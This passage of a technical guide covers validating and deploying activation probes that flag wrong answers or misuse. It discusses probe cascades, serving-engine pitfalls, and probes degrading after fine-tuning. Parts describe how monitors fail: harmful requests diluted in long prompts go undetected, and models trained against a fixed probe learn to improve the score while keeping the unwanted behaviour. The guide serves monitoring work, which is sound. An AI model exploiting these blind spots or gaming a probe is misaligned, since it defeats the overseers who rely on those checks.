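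Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate also affect how thoroughly they check, at least when the reviewers are AIs. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% did, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, out of the nine needed for a full check. An overseer who passes on unflagged answers as "low risk" could likewise lead the next reader to check less.

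The same experiment suggests that a reviewer with a limited number of lookups could find more errors by spreading the lookups across drafts. The AI reviewer found 32% of the planted errors with one lookup per draft and all of them with nine. If all drafts were equally likely to contain an error, checking nine drafts with one lookup each would therefore find nearly three times as many errors as checking one draft with nine. This estimate comes from only 25 faulty drafts for each lookup limit.

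Abstention needs no reviewer, but every false alarm withholds a right answer from the user. If the assistant in the running case withheld all 850 flagged answers, it would still answer 91.5% of questions, and 93.4% of those answers would be right, up from 90%. It would withhold 400 wrong answers and 450 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.125 times as much harm as a right one does good.

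If an alarm triggers a search for evidence, a false alarm only delays the user's answer, so the overseer can set a lower threshold. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR as systems that use a model's internal states to decide when to search. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes reading two separate signals from the hidden states. The system would search when the model lacks knowledge and reason for longer when its knowledge is ambiguous or contradictory. This makes sense, because a search adds little if the model already has the facts but can't reconcile them.

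After a search, the model is no longer answering under the conditions in which the developer validated the probe. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a controller that chooses between searching, verifying, answering and abstaining, and notes that retrieved text can make standard uncertainty scores unreliable. A developer who scores answers again after a search needs a separate threshold for them, calibrated on answers written with retrieved documents.

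A search can also cause false alarms. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool that looks up references in databases, the model caught 99% of the fabricated ones, but the share of valid references it flagged rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. The model tended to flag a reference when a single database had no record of it, even though no database covers every paper. Flagging a reference only when several databases lack it would avoid many of these errors.

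### Passing the doubt to the next component

In a system of several AI agents, one model's answer often goes to another model. Suppose an agent has to choose a web search. It may give its preferred query a probability of 95%, or it may give three queries 36%, 34% and 30%. Either way it sends the same query, and the next component can't tell whether the choice was close. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision is passed on as a query or answer that shows no sign of the uncertainty, and the next component trusts it too much.

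The researchers tested how much of the uncertainty a handoff between components preserves. Qwen-1.5B, a small model, used web search to answer 600 questions, 20 times each. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of the answers and labelled each question as high or low in uncertainty. A second component then had to predict the label from what the first one passed on.

| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
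|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal derived from hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. Under the researchers' strict definition, 79% of the questions had high uncertainty. If the test used that definition and the same mix of questions, always predicting "high" would have matched the description in words.

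In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the particular score that one agent passed to another predicted the label less accurately than a score derived from hidden states. They conclude that a single number loses too much information and that agents should pass on part of their internal state, but the experiment doesn't show this. To predict the label, the second agent has to turn the hidden-state signal into a score of its own, which has an AUROC of 0.874. If the first agent ran the same classifier and sent only the result, the second would do just as well.

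Their better argument for passing on more than a number is that the next component may need the reason for the doubt. An unclear question calls for clarification and weak evidence calls for another search, but a single score can't distinguish the two cases. They didn't test whether the second component made better choices with the richer signal. Because the target was semantic entropy, errors that the first agent repeats every time would still register as low uncertainty. For most systems, a calibrated probe score and a short label for the kind of doubt would be easier to pass on than hidden states, which another model may not be able to use.

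Even an accurate warning can do harm if the system responds to it badly. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, measured on 1,372 steps from only 21 held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On a set of multi-step questions, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most four percentage points.

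Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, where Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. Intervening should therefore help if the agent fails more than 82% of tasks. In the full test, the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 points.

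A better critic wouldn't have helped much on the multi-step questions. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only on tasks that would otherwise fail would add 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always keeping the better result would add 7 to 11. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, often when it already had the right answer, so a simple improvement is to block alarms until the third step.

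The same calculation gives the break-even precision for Theron's doubt markers, which made models recheck sound reasoning as well as faulty reasoning. If an alarm on reasoning steps had the running case's 47% precision, the markers would, on balance, have helped Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 and harmed Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend piloting the intervention on 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without it, before deploying it. That is too few tasks for an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. Fifty tasks would include only about five failures, and an estimate of r from five cases could be off by 20 points or more. With 500 tasks, there would be about 50 failures, and the standard error would be at most 7 points.

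## Running the probe in service and revalidating it

A probe that passes its tests still has to work in a live system, where inputs vary more than in any test set, other software controls how the model runs, and developers keep changing the model. Most published experience with running probes in live systems comes from probes that detect misuse, but an uncertainty probe would face the same engineering problems.

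### Google's probes for Gemini

The best-documented case of probes in service is at Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it put misuse probes into its public Gemini products. These probes classify only the user's input and don't estimate uncertainty.

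The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 short examples, then tested them on inputs of up to a million tokens in which a harmful request appeared among whole code repositories. The simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

Averaging fails on long prompts because ordinary tokens dilute the score of a harmful request. Suppose an ordinary token scores −1 and each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request scores +5. The average is +3 in a prompt of 300 tokens, but −0.9987 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

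Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, because the maximum is +5 at any length. But any of up to a million tokens in a harmless prompt can then set off a false alarm, which is a larger version of the problem with ten-section reports. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages, so a single stray high score usually counts for less.

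| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long inputs worked about as well as the compromise but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The paper says that the probe with learned weights raises too many alarms on long inputs, but the paper's results show that it raises too few.

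Some of the uncertainty probes described earlier, including DRIFT and the grounding probes of Rathmayr and colleagues, also average over a whole response, so they could miss one invented date in a long report in the same way. A developer who has validated such a probe on short answers should also test it on long answers that contain a single error.

### Sending only middling scores to a larger model

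Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. Inputs that the probe scores below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper threshold raise an alarm, and the language model decides the rest. To choose the thresholds, the researchers started by sending every validation case to the language model. They then reassigned the cases with the lowest and highest scores to the probe, at each step choosing those that added the least error per language model call saved.

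When the cascade sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. This error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The paper also reports that a cascade beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The two results probably come from different settings, because checking 8% of prompts of average length would cost about one twelfth as much as checking them all. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

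A cascade could also help the assistant, whose alarm catches 400 errors a day. A larger model could check the 800 answers that score just below the threshold each day. If scores follow bell curves as before, about 180 of those answers would be wrong, and detecting them all would raise the daily catch to 580 errors. The developer would have to measure how many the larger model detects, because answers with middling scores may be hard for it too.

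A probe validated on ordinary traffic is not thereby proven against people who deliberately try to evade it.

### Is any uncertainty probe in service?

Other companies use probes in similar ways. Anthropic found in 2025 that using a probe as the first stage of a misuse filter could cut the filter's cost more than tenfold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that uses a two-stage cascade and linear probes. According to SC Media, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 describes a cybersecurity safeguard whose first stage screens the model's activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that the Japanese company Rakuten uses probes to detect personal data.

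None of these probes estimates whether an answer is wrong. Web searches found no 2026 system card that describes an uncertainty probe in service. This is only weak evidence that no such probe is in service, because a search can miss a passage in a long document and developers don't disclose every monitor they run. But it is consistent with Obeso and colleagues' judgment that their probes for invented details were too unreliable for production.

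### What the serving system changes

In a research experiment, the developer usually controls which texts the model processes together, but a serving engine combines requests from many users and changes the batch at every step as answers finish and new requests arrive. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes under these conditions, including inside vLLM, a widely used serving engine.

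The first problem is matching each hidden state to its user. The engine produces one block of numbers with a row for each token, and the same row can belong to different users at successive steps. The library therefore recomputes the owner and position of every row at each step. A mistake would attach one user's score to another user's answer.

The engine may also store hidden states differently from the software used in training. For Llama models, vLLM postpones an addition until the next layer, so a program that reads only a layer's first output gets only part of the hidden state. The probe would still produce scores, but they would be meaningless. To catch this, Khatri runs the same prompt through both the engine and the training software and requires the hidden states to agree to within 0.1%.

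A third difficulty is choosing which token to read. Many correctness probes read the last token of the answer, which isn't known until the answer ends. The developer can keep the most recent hidden state and score it at that point, or run the finished answer through the model again. Serving engines normally stop once the model picks the marker that ends an answer, so they don't compute a hidden state for that marker. A probe trained on that hidden state would need the second run through the model.

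The developer must also decide whether the probe can stop an answer or only observe it. An inline probe runs before the model writes its next token and can end the answer, although in vLLM at least one more token usually appears first. If the probe is slow, other users in the same batch may also have to wait. The developer can set a time limit and choose whether the answer continues or stops if the probe exceeds it.

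An asynchronous probe reads copies of the hidden states from a queue, so it cannot change the model's computation. If it falls behind, the system must either discard some hidden states or slow the model down. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, discarding lost about half of the hidden states, while waiting for the probe cut the model's speed by 53%. Discarding could easily remove the one token that a probe for detecting invented dates needs.

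Probes may add little delay, but the evidence is limited. In Khatri's test of GPT-2 on a laptop processor, eight small neural networks running inline added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds. Khatri hasn't measured the delay on the graphics processors (GPUs) that production systems use, where each step is much shorter.

If the assistant shows its text as it writes, a probe that reads the end of the answer can raise an alarm only after the user has seen most of it. The developer must then either hold back the answer until the probe has scored it or use a probe that scores each token as it appears.

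### How far numerical settings move the score

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change a sum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 again gives 256. But adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Batch size can affect the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, so the model's hidden states for one request can depend slightly on how many other requests the system is handling.

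Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes that detect sentiment and spam in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each comparison, Khatri ran the same inputs under two settings that differed in batch size or number format. The table shows how often the probe's classification changed.

| Where the probe reads | All cases | Both runs wrote matching tokens | The runs' tokens differed |
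|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding alone almost never changed a verdict. Most changes happened because rounding made the model generate a different token, after which the two texts diverged. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

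Average accuracy doesn't show most of these changes. At the 20th token, it moved by only 0.31 percentage points, because almost as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. For an uncertainty probe, a changed verdict may be correct, since a different text may be a different answer. But if an auditor investigates an alarm by asking the model the same question again, the model may not give the answer that caused it. The system should therefore store the exact text and score, so that the auditor can rerun the probe on that text.

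An uncertainty probe's verdicts could change more often than these probes' verdicts did. Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to detect, and a probe that separates right from wrong answers less clearly will probably have more scores near its threshold. Khatri also tested only batches of up to 16 requests, which is small for a production system.

One setting, float16 (another 16-bit format), failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's hidden states exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and most of the stored values became "not a number". In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a simple alarm would not go off for any answer. The software should raise an alarm whenever a score is invalid.

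### Why a model update can void a probe

A probe's weights define a fixed direction, but fine-tuning can move the hidden states so that right and wrong answers no longer differ along it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, left the probes unchanged and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Each update was either quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, or fine-tuning with adapters. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and prompts that a model should refuse.

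| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 2% of cases | none |
| Fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

The fall in AUROC also depended on what the probe was detecting. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal data but in only 8% for prompts that a model should refuse. The fall in AUROC could also understate how much worse a probe worked as an alarm. For harmful requests, the median fall was only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

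Retraining the probes recovered nearly all of the loss in a smaller test, so the hidden states still contained the information. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 damaged cases tested, although a case only had to regain half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired.

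This repair may not be enough for an uncertainty probe, because fine-tuning can also change which questions the model gets wrong. Duan's labels stayed correct after every update because whether a message contains personal data doesn't depend on the model. A repaired uncertainty probe might recognise the old model's errors but miss the new model's, and only newly labelled answers can reveal this.

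### What a refitted probe shows

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked probes across checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training. The probes identified which word a prompt had assigned to a name, much like those of Karim and colleagues. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the accuracy of a probe trained on the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint limited the fall to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. Elsewhere, they report that a refitted probe showed no trend over this training, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

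The refitted probe shows that the information was still recoverable from the updated model. It doesn't show whether the remaining loss occurred because information was missing or because it had become harder for a linear probe to read. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Refitting also changes the scale of the scores, so a developer can't keep the old alarm threshold.

An update can also make a probe more accurate. In another model, supervised fine-tuning raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953, while the model's failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. After a similar drop in failures, a correctness probe would have fewer than a third as many model errors for training and testing.

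Training a model on a probe's score can make that score unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that when the probe stayed fixed, the model learned to get a better score but kept the unwanted behaviour. Training with continually updated probes did improve behaviour, and newly trained probes could still detect the property afterwards. A better score from a fixed probe used in training is therefore not evidence that the model behaves better, and the developer should keep the audit probe out of training.

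After fine-tuning, the developer should label a fresh set of the new model's answers and use it to test the old probe at its old threshold, a refitted probe and the baselines. If 100 of the answers are wrong and 900 are right, an AUROC near 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.025, so a fall of 0.05 is barely detectable. Labelling 4,000 answers instead of 1,000 would halve the standard error.

### The validation record

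Between retests, the overseer can track the daily number of alarms. The assistant's alarm flags about 850 answers a day, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 28. A jump to 950 would suggest that the questions or the model had changed, unless past weeks show swings of that size. A steady number doesn't show that the probe still works, because random scores could also flag 850 answers.

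Reviewers who read only flagged answers never see the errors the alarm misses. They should also check a random sample of unflagged answers. In the running example, 6.6% of unflagged answers are wrong, so a weekly sample of 300 should contain about 20 errors.

The record below is filled in for the running assistant. Its daily totals match the earlier examples, and the remaining details are invented.

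| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The answer is wrong. A language model labels answers against a key, and a person agreed with 96% of 200 labels. |
| Model version | Release 4 in bfloat16, with system prompt 12. The log stores the serving engine's version. |
| Reading | Layer 16, last token of the answer before the end marker. Users see the answer after scoring. |
| Data | 14,000 of the assistant's own answers: 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation, 1,000 for the threshold and 4,000 for testing. All answers to related questions stay in one set. |
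| Baselines | Question features, answer text and output confidence together: AUROC 0.81. With the probe added: 0.84, a gain of 0.03 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05), or about 60 more errors caught a day. The alarm uses the combined score. |
| Transfer tests | New topics: 0.80. Answers over 1,000 words: 0.74. Calculations: 0.61, below output confidence at 0.66, so the alarm and the totals here exclude calculations. |
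| Threshold | Fixed before testing. It flagged 180 of 3,600 right answers (5%) and 160 of 400 wrong ones (40%). |
| Unit of alarm | One answer. Reviewers get about 850 a day, of which 400 are wrong. |
| Missed errors | About 600 a day. The alarm caught 55% of errors that varied between samples and 15% of those the model repeated every time. |
| Full retest | Any fine-tuning, new adapter or new base model. |
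| Retest on newly labelled answers | A new system prompt, answer format, search tool, language or type of question; an unusual number of alarms; or more than 30 errors in the weekly sample of 300. |
| Replay of stored answers | A new serving engine, number format, batch setting or quantization. If scores move enough to change more than 1% of verdicts, run the full retest. |
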